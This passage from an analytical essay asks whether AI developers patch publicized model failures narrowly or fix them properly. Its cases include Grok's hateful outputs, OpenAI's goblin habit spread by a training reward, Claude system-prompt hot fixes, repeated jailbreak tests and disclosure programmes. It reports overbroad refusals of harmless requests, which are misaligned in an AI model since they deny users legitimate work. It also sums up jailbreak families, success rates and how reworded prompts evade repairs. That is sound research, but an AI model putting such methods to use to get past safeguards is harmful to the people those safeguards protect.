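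Grok had similar failures before and after the one in July 2025. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized edit to the prompt, began publishing its prompts and promised stricter review of changes to them. In July, bad instructions reached Grok through another part of the code. A week after the July failure, xAI adjusted the prompt again because Grok, when asked for its surname, searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and gave that as its name. In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Within weeks, Grok's sexualized images of real people caused an outcry.

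xAI therefore responded to each failure quickly, and sometimes removed what had set it off, but the broader class of hateful output continued. The November failure doesn't prove that the July repair was narrow, since a different fault could have caused it. It does show that the restructuring fell short of preventing further abuse.

### OpenAI's goblins, 2025–2026

The goblin habit was mostly harmless, and OpenAI had found its cause before the press took an interest. In late April 2026, people noticed the line about creatures in the instructions for Codex, which OpenAI had posted online. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* pointed out that the line appeared twice. A member of the Codex team partly confirmed the reason on X and denied that it was a marketing gimmick. OpenAI published its full account on 29 April, a day after the story became a popular joke.

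The company had first investigated in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look especially alarming at the time, and the mentions continued.

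ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI found a strong clue. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which works out to nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as without that personality. Its system prompt called for playful language, which explained part of the habit. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

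But OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, and goblins were multiplying without it too. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. Reinforcement learning had taught the model a habit that did not stay within the setting where it earned a reward. OpenAI also reuses some of its models' answers as examples for later training. Once some of those answers contained goblins, the next round of training could make them more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples turned up many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

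OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March and corrected the reward and the data for later training. GPT-5.5, which was already in training by then, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Restarting its training just to reduce these mentions would clearly not have been worthwhile, so OpenAI used the line in the Codex prompt instead. OpenAI's account includes a command that lets users remove that line. The best test of the changes to the reward and data is how often models trained afterwards mention goblins.

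Someone who had seen only the Codex prompt would have taken this for a crude patch for a single failure, with no deeper fix. The root-cause fix came before the press attention, so press attention can't explain it. OpenAI's employees and users found the habit odd, and its researchers were curious about it. The investigation also produced tools that OpenAI can use on other faults, which makes the work easier to justify than if it had only fixed the goblins.

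The goblins are also connected to the flattery episode. In its first statement after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to let users choose from several default personalities, partly because no single one could suit everyone. Training for that feature later produced the goblins. OpenAI might have built the feature anyway, but the sequence illustrates how a response to one publicized failure can contribute to another.

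### Three cases from 2024

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, answers written by a model, above its search results for American users. Within about ten days people were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day. The Verge reported on 24 May that Google was removing the answers for particular searches by hand. Google confirmed that it was removing some of them, and said it was also using the examples to develop broader improvements. On 30 May Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said that Google doesn't simply fix searches one by one, and announced more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less reliance on satire and forum posts.

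Some failures came back despite fixes. In June 2024 Google was again telling people how much glue to put on pizza, this time drawing on news coverage of the original error. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Google gave misleading answers about normal liver test results. Google removed the answers for the exact searches in the report, but The Guardian found that slightly different wordings, in effect held-out variants, still produced them.

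Google had handled an earlier embarrassment differently. In February 2024, its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google apologized within about a day, and on 22 February it stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people. The next day it explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Google restored pictures of people in late August with a new image model, at first for paying users. Turning off the feature stopped every variant of the fault but also blocked millions of harmless pictures for six months. Google could more easily do without one chatbot feature than without its new search answers.

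Avoiding stereotypes, the original aim of the tuning, remained difficult. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that a newer Google image model nearly always generated a white woman surrounded by Black children when asked for a volunteer helping children in Africa.

OpenAI seems to have crudely patched some of ChatGPT's false statements about people by blocking their names. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and unblocked it within days. Several other names caused the same error. One belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely named him as a culprit in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. Another belonged to Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused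 of sexual harassment. OpenAI never fully explained the blocks, but the most likely explanation is a filter for people who had complained.

A filter that blocks a person's name settles one complaint, but it also prevents ChatGPT from discussing anyone else with that name and does nothing for the next person it makes false claims about. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely described him as the murderer of two of his sons.

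### Faults that never made the news

Measuring the effect of publicity would require comparing these episodes with similar faults that stayed obscure. The closest thing to such a comparison is a study by Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford, which Vladimir Gubailovsky described for the Russian magazine TechInsider in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026). The researchers took 50 oddities of language models from widely cited research papers and gave the papers' own prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the oddities had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after a paper first described them. A tendency to overthink simple arithmetic was gone in six weeks, while a stereotype of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

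Many faults therefore disappear without a scandal, some because models improve in general, so the disappearance of a famous fault doesn't by itself show that developers responded to publicity. The comparison is rough, because developers read widely cited papers and could have known about these faults, and because a test that reuses the published prompts can't distinguish a general improvement from a patch for those prompts.

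Sycophancy was one of only three oddities that had grown stronger, despite all the attention it received in 2025. This conflicts with OpenAI's own figures, perhaps because the study covered other companies' models or measured a different kind of sycophancy. Users also disagree. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some say ChatGPT flatters much less than it did, some say it is as bad as ever, and others say the flattery has only become harder to notice.

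The table sets out the six episodes. Where it lists a relative of the original failure, the cause may have been different.

| Case | What went public | First public response | First fix | Later fix | Did it or a relative return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery and support for bad ideas | About two days after the release | New system prompt, then a rollback from 28 April | New release rules; GPT-5 trained against sycophancy | Milder sycophancy persisted in tests through 2026 |
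| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler | Within two days of the update | Replies disabled after 16 hours | Old instructions removed, system restructured (by xAI's account), prompt published | Yes, including Holocaust denial in November 2025 |
| Goblins, April 2026 | A prompt line forbidding talk of creatures | About one day | The prompt line itself, already in place | Reward removed and data filtered for later models, before the publicity | Yes, in GPT-5.5, which began training before the fix |
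| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza | Within days | Answers removed for particular searches | More than a dozen wider changes | Yes, the glue in June 2024 and faulty health answers in January 2026 |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | Historically false pictures of people | About one day | All pictures of people switched off | New image model in August 2024 | A report of the opposite fault, racial stereotypes, in December 2025 |
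| Blocked names, November 2024 | ChatGPT breaking off at certain names | Within days | "David Mayer" unblocked | No general fix announced at the time | Yes, a complaint in March 2025 about another false accusation |

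## Published system prompts: a written record of quick fixes

Much of what outsiders know about those six episodes comes from companies' public statements. A system prompt is a different kind of evidence because the developer writes it to steer the model. It is dated and gives the developer's exact words, and anyone can compare it line by line with the previous version. An instruction that appears in one version but not in a later one was probably a quick fix, or at least something the developer no longer thought worth including. Developers rarely give their reasons, so outsiders have to infer them from the wording and timing.

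### Which prompts outsiders can read

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude website and apps, in an archive going back to July 2024. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major AI company to do this for its chat products, although xAI has also posted prompts for Grok since May 2025. Anthropic sometimes edits the prompt of a model already in use. On 19 November 2025, it added a line about rude users to the prompts of two existing models (Willison, 2025).

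The archive is incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it contains one version of the core prompt for each current model, the version the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions it uses in chats with web search, and the archive also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex as part of the program's open-source code, which is how people found the line about goblins. ChatGPT's prompts generally become known only when users get the model to repeat them.

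xAI posts Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where every edit leaves a record. In July 2025 Grok was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, so xAI told it to rely on independent analysis. To deal with the surname problem, xAI also told it to avoid searching for information about itself, and later added three words to that instruction: "even when asked". These edits, which Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, collected as they happened, look like a patch followed by a patch to the patch.

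But xAI updated the public copy of the prompt by hand, and at least one of the lines it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts had never appeared there. Willison had already guessed from the published prompt that different lines were the cause, and he had no way of knowing that the relevant text was missing.

Leaked copies are often more complete than published ones, but a model may misquote its own instructions. In May 2025 a user got Claude 3.7 to reveal a prompt of 16,739 words. Drew Breunig, who writes about AI products, found that nearly 80% of it concerned tools. The published prompts of 2026 are much shorter, at roughly 3,200 to 3,700 words according to *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, by a programmer named Flavio. Readers can compare leaked and published copies where they overlap. Breunig (2026) worked from a leaked copy in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1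 System Prompt*, and the new lines he quotes on tone and self-harm match Anthropic's published text.

### The letter-counting instruction

Breunig noticed several lines in the Claude 3.7 prompt that looked like hot fixes, short instructions that deal with a fault until a better repair is ready. One told Claude to count letters, words or characters by numbering each one before it answered. Chatbots had become notorious for miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". Another told Claude to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before solving it, because people liked to change one detail and watch the model answer the familiar version.

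In June 2025, Breunig (2025) compared this prompt with the one for Claude 4, which Anthropic had released the month before. He reported that all the hot fixes were gone, yet that Claude now answered the strawberry question correctly. He concluded that Anthropic was "almost certainly" dealing with the old faults in post-training, through reinforcement learning.

The new prompt added a hot fix, an instruction that Claude never open an answer by calling a question good, great or fascinating. GPT-4o's flattery had made news about a month earlier, which Breunig thought was too late for Anthropic to train Claude 4 against the same fault. If he was right, one company's publicized failure had led a competitor to patch its own product.

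Breunig describes a regular cycle in which a developer adds a line to the prompt after someone notices a fault, then trains the next model to avoid that fault and deletes the line. By then, the new model has other faults. If this is right, the quick fix is a stopgap while the company works on something better, which fits the more favourable view of developers' incentives.

The evidence for the training step is weak. Breunig reported trying one trick question, the most famous of its kind. By 2025 the web was full of discussions of how many Rs are in "strawberry", so a model could have learned the answer without getting better at counting. The deleted instruction applied to every word, so a fairer check would use unfamiliar words, as later tests with altered questions do. It would also compare Claude 3.7 with and without the instruction, since Anthropic may have been guarding against a mistake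 the model no longer made.

"All" also seems too strong. Breunig counted a line stating that Donald Trump was president among the Claude 3.7 fixes, and Willison found such a passage in the prompt for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic had either kept it or needed to put it back.

### Fixes that came back, and fixes that stayed

The later prompts are a better test of the life cycle. Opus 4.6's prompt included an instruction for Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 omitted this instruction, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused those words. Fable 5's prompt in June also omitted it, but the instruction returned in Fable 5.1's prompt in September, with an added explanation that such words sound disingenuous.

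Breunig thought the line in Fable 5.1 was a new hot fix. He guessed that the habit had been hard to train out or had been reported too late, and suggested watching whether the line survived into the next generation. The longer record suggests that the habit had returned, since Anthropic had added the instruction, dropped it and needed it again within seven months. Opus and Fable are different models, so new training may have brought the habit back after an earlier repair had worked. Either way, the line's removal in April did not mean that the habit was gone for good.

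Other fixes have lasted. A popular way to make a chatbot look bad is to demand a yes or no on a controversial question and post a screenshot of the answer. Opus 4.7's prompt allowed Claude to decline to give the short answer and explain why, and both Fable prompts contain a briefer version of the same rule. Neither includes the anti-flattery line from Claude 4, which covered only compliments at the start of an answer, one of the more superficial forms of sycophancy.

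Corrections of fact have the clearest end point. Anthropic had to tell older models who was president because their training data stopped too early for them to know reliably. It dropped that passage with Opus 4.7, which had reliable knowledge up to January 2026. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a similar notice from the Opus 5 prompt. In it, Anthropic explained that it had suspended Fable 5 in June because of US government export controls, and told Claude not to deny this. Fable 5.1, whose knowledge runs to the end of June, has no such notice in its published prompt. In both cases, newer training data fairly clearly replaced the quick fix by supplying the missing fact.

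### Counting the changes from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Willison's comparisons cover only the changes that interested him, so they can't be used to count all of them. But Anthropic published both Fable prompts in English on the Russian and German pages of its documentation, *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Apart from model names, dates, product information and a cross-reference, the prompts differ in 16 places, counting each rewritten passage once. Anthropic made 11 additions and two deletions, and rewrote three passages.

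| Probable reason | Changes | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Public complaint | 1 | "Genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" |
| Legal precaution | 2 | Song lyrics and other texts; artworks, characters and logos |
| Safety or accuracy, with no known public trigger | 5 | Illegal drugs; claims that self-harm helps; facts Claude can't verify; names the user hasn't given; over-reliance on Claude (deleted) |
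| Product design | 8 | Brevity (two changes); bullet points; answers spread over several turns; the number of questions Claude asks; updates during long tasks; replies after using tools; rude users |

These labels are judgements, since Anthropic didn't give its reasons. Five of the 16 changes look like quick fixes because each forbids something very specific: the three overused words, ending a task with a bare "Done.", telling people that self-harm helps, guessing someone's name from an email address, and giving unverified figures without a warning. Only the first is known to have followed a public complaint. Anthropic probably found the other problems through its own tests or users' feedback, so publicity isn't the only thing that leads a company to make quick fixes.

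The two copyright changes nevertheless make up about half of the new wording. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) suggests that the timing was no coincidence. The change came within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of song lyrics. The new rules can't undo that training, only stop Claude from producing more examples for the publishers to complain about.

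These rules are also much broader than a patch for a single failure. The rule on lyrics covers a single chorus, a melody written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time and claims as their own song. Once Claude has refused, it must keep refusing reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. A developer can therefore use a prompt to try to fix a whole class of failures, and accept that Claude will refuse some harmless requests. In one example in the prompt, Claude refuses to draw a blue hedgehog on a child's birthday banner and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead.

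Willison tried that request, and Claude gave nearly the same answer as the example in the prompt, including the axolotl. He ran the test for fun, but it has the same weakness as Breunig's strawberry question because it reuses a published example.

### Why an instruction disappears

Developers sometimes confirm that they plan to replace a prompt fix with training. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and that it could do better in some areas of child safety. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt and was working on training fixes for later models. Anthropic made this quick fix before any failure of the model was publicized. Three months later, Fable 5.1's prompt still contained every line on self-harm from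 Fable 5's, plus a new one. Breunig assumes that Anthropic also trains its models on such rules, and sees the new line as an extra nudge where safety conflicts with a model's tendency to please people.

A developer may delete a line from a published prompt because training has made it unnecessary, or because the line has moved elsewhere. Fable 5's published prompt let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning, while Fable 5.1's no longer mentions that option. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about this, it described detailed rules and attributed them to another, unpublished part of its instructions. A comparison of the published prompts alone would have suggested that the rules were gone.

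Old instructions can also start to do harm. Breunig blamed Fable 5's dense prose partly on a prompt that discouraged bullet points without explaining why, and Fable 5.1's prompt relaxed the rule. The leaked Fable 5 prompt specified how many searches to make for questions of varying difficulty. Its successor tells Claude to use as many as it needs, perhaps because the model had followed the numbers too literally.

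Anthropic has made much larger cuts to the prompt for Claude Code, its programming tool. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, a member of Anthropic's technical staff explains that the newest models work better with fewer instructions and examples. Flavio adds that the old instructions had started to conflict and that Anthropic saw no clear drop on its coding tests after the cut. Cuts that large could remove a fix because it interfered with other instructions, whether or not anyone had corrected the fault it addressed.

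Competition may be another reason. Fable 5's prompt told Claude not to foster over-reliance or encourage people to keep talking to it. Anthropic deleted that paragraph for Fable 5.1, but kept a line telling Claude to respect a user's wish to end the conversation. Breunig suggested two possible explanations. The innocent one is that the rule had made Claude end conversations too abruptly, and the worse one is that people were using Claude less.

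Outsiders could narrow down these explanations by testing the model without its prompt. The published prompts don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, so researchers can use it to test the model alone on old trick questions and unfamiliar variants. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Opus 5 and found that it handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Training had therefore not made those instructions redundant, and businesses that use the API have to write their own. The public record shows only which version of the prompt dropped the letter-counting line, and anything that replaced it would be in training that Anthropic doesn't publish.

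## Repeated tests and reports of known jailbreaks

Developers keep their training private, but anyone can try old jailbreaks on a new model. If only the famous ones have stopped working, the developer has probably patched what people published. If new jailbreaks have also become harder to find, the developer has made a broader change. Researchers have run both kinds of test since 2023.

### The prompts that failed in November 2023

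For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and various websites since December 2022. A typical prompt is text that a user adds to a question the model would otherwise refuse. The researchers sorted the prompts into 131 families and picked 55 prompts from the 11 major families and 129 from the rest. They tested these prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, using 390 questions that OpenAI's rules did not allow. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model answered the question.

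| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | Major families, average | Major families, best prompt | Smaller families, average | Smaller families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 | 100 |
| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 100 |
| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 | 86.7 |

(The model answered so many of the bare questions because the rules also covered things like legal advice and political campaigning, which it often gave to anyone who asked.)

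The November version was evidently reacting to the jailbreak prompts themselves. It didn't refuse more of the harmful questions when they were asked without a jailbreak prompt, as it would have if it had become more careful about harm. It also refused harmless questions, such as the sum of one and one, when Shen and colleagues put them inside jailbreak prompts that no longer worked. They suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard against such prompts without announcing it.

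The false positives from this repair affected almost no honest customers, because hardly any of them paste a jailbreak around an arithmetic problem.

The repair also covered more than the famous prompts. Between June and November, the success rate fell by 85% for the major families and by 74% for the smaller ones, whose prompts few people at OpenAI can have read one by one. But three prompts from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time. And when Shen and colleagues slightly altered the wording of the 55 major prompts, average success rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the alteration. The repair stopped some of these held-out variants, but it seems to have worked less well the less a prompt resembled known ones.

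### Every two weeks in early 2024

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks with a range of jailbreak methods. On 16 February, the success rates of all but one method dropped on GPT-3.5. Prompts that people had written and shared online largely stopped working, while the success rates of three automated methods that generate new prompts remained fairly stable.

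On the same day, OpenAI switched customers who asked for GPT-3.5 by its general name from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024. Together with the earlier study, this means OpenAI had a version that resisted the known prompts by November, but programs using the general name stayed on a vulnerable one for three more months. The delay may have had a good reason, since businesses dislike sudden changes in a model they have built on. GPT-4's general name still pointed to its June 2023 version, and its results barely changed. In the study's main test, one of the most popular human-written prompts succeeded on 62% of the questions put to GPT-4.

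The press had long known about these prompts. Chu and colleagues cite a February 2023 Washington Post article about the most famous family of them, yet the June version of GPT-3.5 was as easy to jailbreak as the March version. By contrast, developers usually dealt with the embarrassing outputs of 2024 and 2025 within days. The comparison is a little unfair, because a dated version is meant to stay the same, and OpenAI could have protected the ChatGPT website by other means in the meantime. Neither study tested the website.

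Testers can't tell why a jailbreak stopped working. Developers often improve safety without mentioning it in their release notes. Chu and colleagues saw jailbreak success rates shift slightly even when a model's version name hadn't changed, and suspected small, unannounced updates.

Their tests of add-on defences found old attacks much easier to recognize than new ones. One small filter cut the success rate of human-written prompts, and of most automated methods that start from such prompts, to nearly zero. Two methods that don't start from known prompts still worked more than half the time. With eight defences running at once, the four most persistent methods, none of which relies on known prompts, succeeded in 17% to 34% of cases. A developer can therefore block known jailbreaks with little effort, but stopping the remaining attacks will take more work.

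### Hours of expert work

Old jailbreak prompts are a poor measure of how safe a current model is. A better measure is how long a specialist needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in partnership with the leading developers, has measured this for several years. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

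The jailbreaks had nevertheless become harder to find. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the earlier one in 10 minutes, because an attack that was already public still worked on it. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

Among models in a public competition, a standard measure of capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. UK AI Security Institute staff attribute the differences between models mostly to how much effort and money companies put into their defences, and to which systems they choose to defend.

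Xander Davies, who works on the institute's jailbreak team, reported in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. This complicates Scott Alexander's 2022 argument that companies might have been patching symptoms because they knew no better method. A company whose model resists experts for five hours on one subject but only 10 minutes on another knows a better method and has not applied it everywhere.

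Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they learned from the last model. The published comparisons cover only a handful of systems, which the UK AI Security Institute does not name, so outsiders can't match a developer's defences to its commercial position. The published times may also be going out of date, because in February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

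In spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. So nobody outside the company knows whether the updates stopped that jailbreak or its variants.

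The same thing happened with the next model, GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. Taken alone, this looks much like patching one failure at a time, except that the failures were private and the patches came before the release.

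But OpenAI also worked on the wider class of jailbreaks. It used automated attacks to look for universal jailbreaks that nobody had reported, and it trained GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, with new methods for resisting them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

How much a repeated jailbreak test proves depends on which jailbreaks it includes. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI describes checking that jailbreaks from earlier rounds still fail. A model patched against each of those jailbreaks individually would also pass that check. OpenAI also ran new automated attacks, which come closer to testing held-out variants, but it designed those attacks and graded the results itself.

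### Is protection strongest where attention is?

The results suggest that public embarrassment doesn't decide where developers spend their money on defences. Jailbreaking a model to produce toxic answers, which people like to screenshot, takes about ten minutes. It takes hours for biological misuse, which responsible researchers don't post about. Davies observed that a new model can look very robust in its developer's report, and that people on Twitter then quickly post something toxic it has said.

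This is the opposite of what one would expect from Anderson's argument about who bears the consequences of failures. Perhaps an insult produced by a jailbreak isn't very embarrassing because readers know that somebody worked to get it. Grok's praise for Hitler did more damage because it sometimes came unprompted.

Another possible explanation is that strict filters also block legitimate requests. The UK AI Security Institute points out that misuse may be easier to defend against in areas with few harmless uses, since a strict filter will block fewer legitimate requests there. Such a filter can still block too much, as Anthropic found when its first filter for Fable 5 blocked nearly every question about biology.

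Cyberattacks help test the explanation that developers protect only subjects where safeguards would block few legitimate requests. Programmers and defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, so if that explanation were right, cyber jailbreaks should have stayed easy. Jailbreaking GPT-5.5 took six hours, which is not easy. By then OpenAI had rated a series of models, starting with GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable in cyberattacks under its own risk policy, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card describes an expanded set of safeguards against such misuse. No one has published a time for an earlier OpenAI model on the same requests, so it is an inference that OpenAI's models became harder to jailbreak.

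So protection seems to follow attention from governments, specialist testers and the companies' own risk teams much more than it follows viral posts. This is mildly encouraging, since these groups care more about dangerous failures than funny ones. But a harm that interests none of them, such as help with writing fraudulent letters, may stay in the ten-minute category for a long time.

### Who accepts a report

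A developer can fix an outsider's jailbreak only if it hears about it. Shen and colleagues told five organizations, including OpenAI, about their results. By the time they submitted their paper, they had received one acknowledgement, from the research group LMSYS.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the situation in August 2026 as only somewhat better. Rich Barton-Cooper has found serious jailbreaks in several families of models. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, including OpenAI. Both would benefit from the changes they propose, but they have also used the existing disclosure channels. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using only combinations of simple methods that were already public.

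The table summarizes their account.

| Developer and subject | Who can report | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Researchers it accepts | A confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings |
| Anthropic: the same weapons | Researchers it accepts | No disclosure without consent, even of jailbreaks it has fixed |
| Anthropic: cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, unpaid | No confidentiality agreement; researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing, and can tell other affected companies |
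| Google | Users, through buttons and forms in the product | No way to describe the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Anyone, by email | No stated terms; its paid programme excludes faults in the model |
| Meta | Nobody, under its programme for security flaws | The programme excludes jailbreaks |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A report this serious deserved an answer, though one ignored email can't establish a company's policy.

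Confidentiality terms affect developers' incentive to patch. Arora and colleagues found that software vendors patch sooner once a flaw is public. Software researchers and vendors traditionally compromise on an embargo of a few months, after which the researcher can publish even if the flaw isn't fixed. An agreement with no end date removes that deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay secret. But they want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms once the developer has made a fix or a reasonable period has passed, and to tell governments and other affected companies. Under the present terms, it is unclear whether a researcher who has signed can warn a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Some researchers avoid these restrictions by posting their findings on X, which gives the developer a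 strong reason to patch quickly but also lets anyone use the jailbreak.

The company that receives a report also decides how serious it is, often by criteria it doesn't publish. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate reports as less serious. Gleave's organization, which has contacts at most of the large companies, finds that these companies listen but dispute the severity and set their own timetable for any fix.

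Developers may also have a legal reason not to respond to reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a risk "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A developer that acknowledges a report and then fixes the fault slowly, or only in part, has created evidence against itself. There is little evidence that this fear influences developers. The essay cites OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm, though the company later withdrew that support. This shows that OpenAI worries about lawsuits, as any large company does, but not that it ignores reports because of them. Ignoring reports could also increase a developer's legal risk, since a court may judge a company harshly for refusing to read them.

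### One company, two channels

Anthropic runs a private programme for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons and an open one for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside pressure explains the difference and that the severity of the risk can't. The American government suspended Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly over its cyber capabilities, and Anthropic badly needed to show that it took reports of cyber jailbreaks seriously. It opened the cyber programme after the suspension.

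The timing makes this persuasive, but the subjects also differ in the benefits and risks of disclosure. Security researchers have published software flaws for decades, and defenders can use what they publish to repair their own systems. The public has no comparable way to fix its vulnerability to a pathogen, so careless disclosure of a biological jailbreak has fewer benefits and possibly much worse consequences. A careful company might keep such reports confidential for reasons unrelated to its reputation. But this doesn't justify all of the secrecy, because there seems to be little danger in letting a researcher announce, after the fix, that a jailbreak existed and how many weeks it lasted.

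Even on the less generous reading, the pressure led to an open channel for reports, but not necessarily to better repairs. Anthropic could receive a hundred reports and block only the hundred prompts they describe.

Google refuses to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and relies instead on the reporting tools in its products. Its argument has some merit, because a programme that pays for each jailbreak and closes each report when the prompt stops working would encourage the narrow patches that Google says are inadequate. The UK AI Security Institute's repeated successes also suggest that blocking individual attacks leaves others available.

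Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some fixes are much quicker than Google claims, because defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, developers can use reports of individual jailbreaks to make these broader fixes. Blocking a class is not the same as removing whatever makes the model vulnerable, so Google could be right about the root cause. It could still be wrong to turn the examples away, because long-term work needs them too. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report illegal content, but they could not explain how they had obtained it, which is what a team looking for the cause would most want to know.

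### No public record of how long fixes take

For ordinary software, researchers can look up when a vendor learned of a flaw and when it released the patch, which let Arora and colleagues measure the effect of disclosure. No comparable public record exists for jailbreaks. The developers know the dates, but the researchers who reported the jailbreaks have often signed agreements not to reveal those dates.

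Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company at once under a limited embargo. The body would then publish how often jailbreaks occur in each model, how serious they are and how long they take to fix. They base this proposal on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre, but the tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

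If the statistics measured the time until the reported prompt stopped working, the fastest developer would be the one that blocked only that prompt, which a safeguard like the one in GPT-3.5 could do within hours. A fairer statistic would include the time until altered versions of the prompt also failed and the model answered harmless questions in the same wrapping.

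## Altered-question tests: whether closed benchmark gaps stay closed

Rewording is as useful for testing benchmark scores as for testing jailbreak repairs. A benchmark is a standard set of questions that companies use to compare their models, and a low score on a famous one is also a publicized failure. A developer can raise the score by training the model on the benchmark's own questions, on similar questions, or on the underlying skill. Testers can roughly tell which it trained on by changing the names, numbers or structure of the questions and measuring how much the score falls.

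### What a changed question reveals

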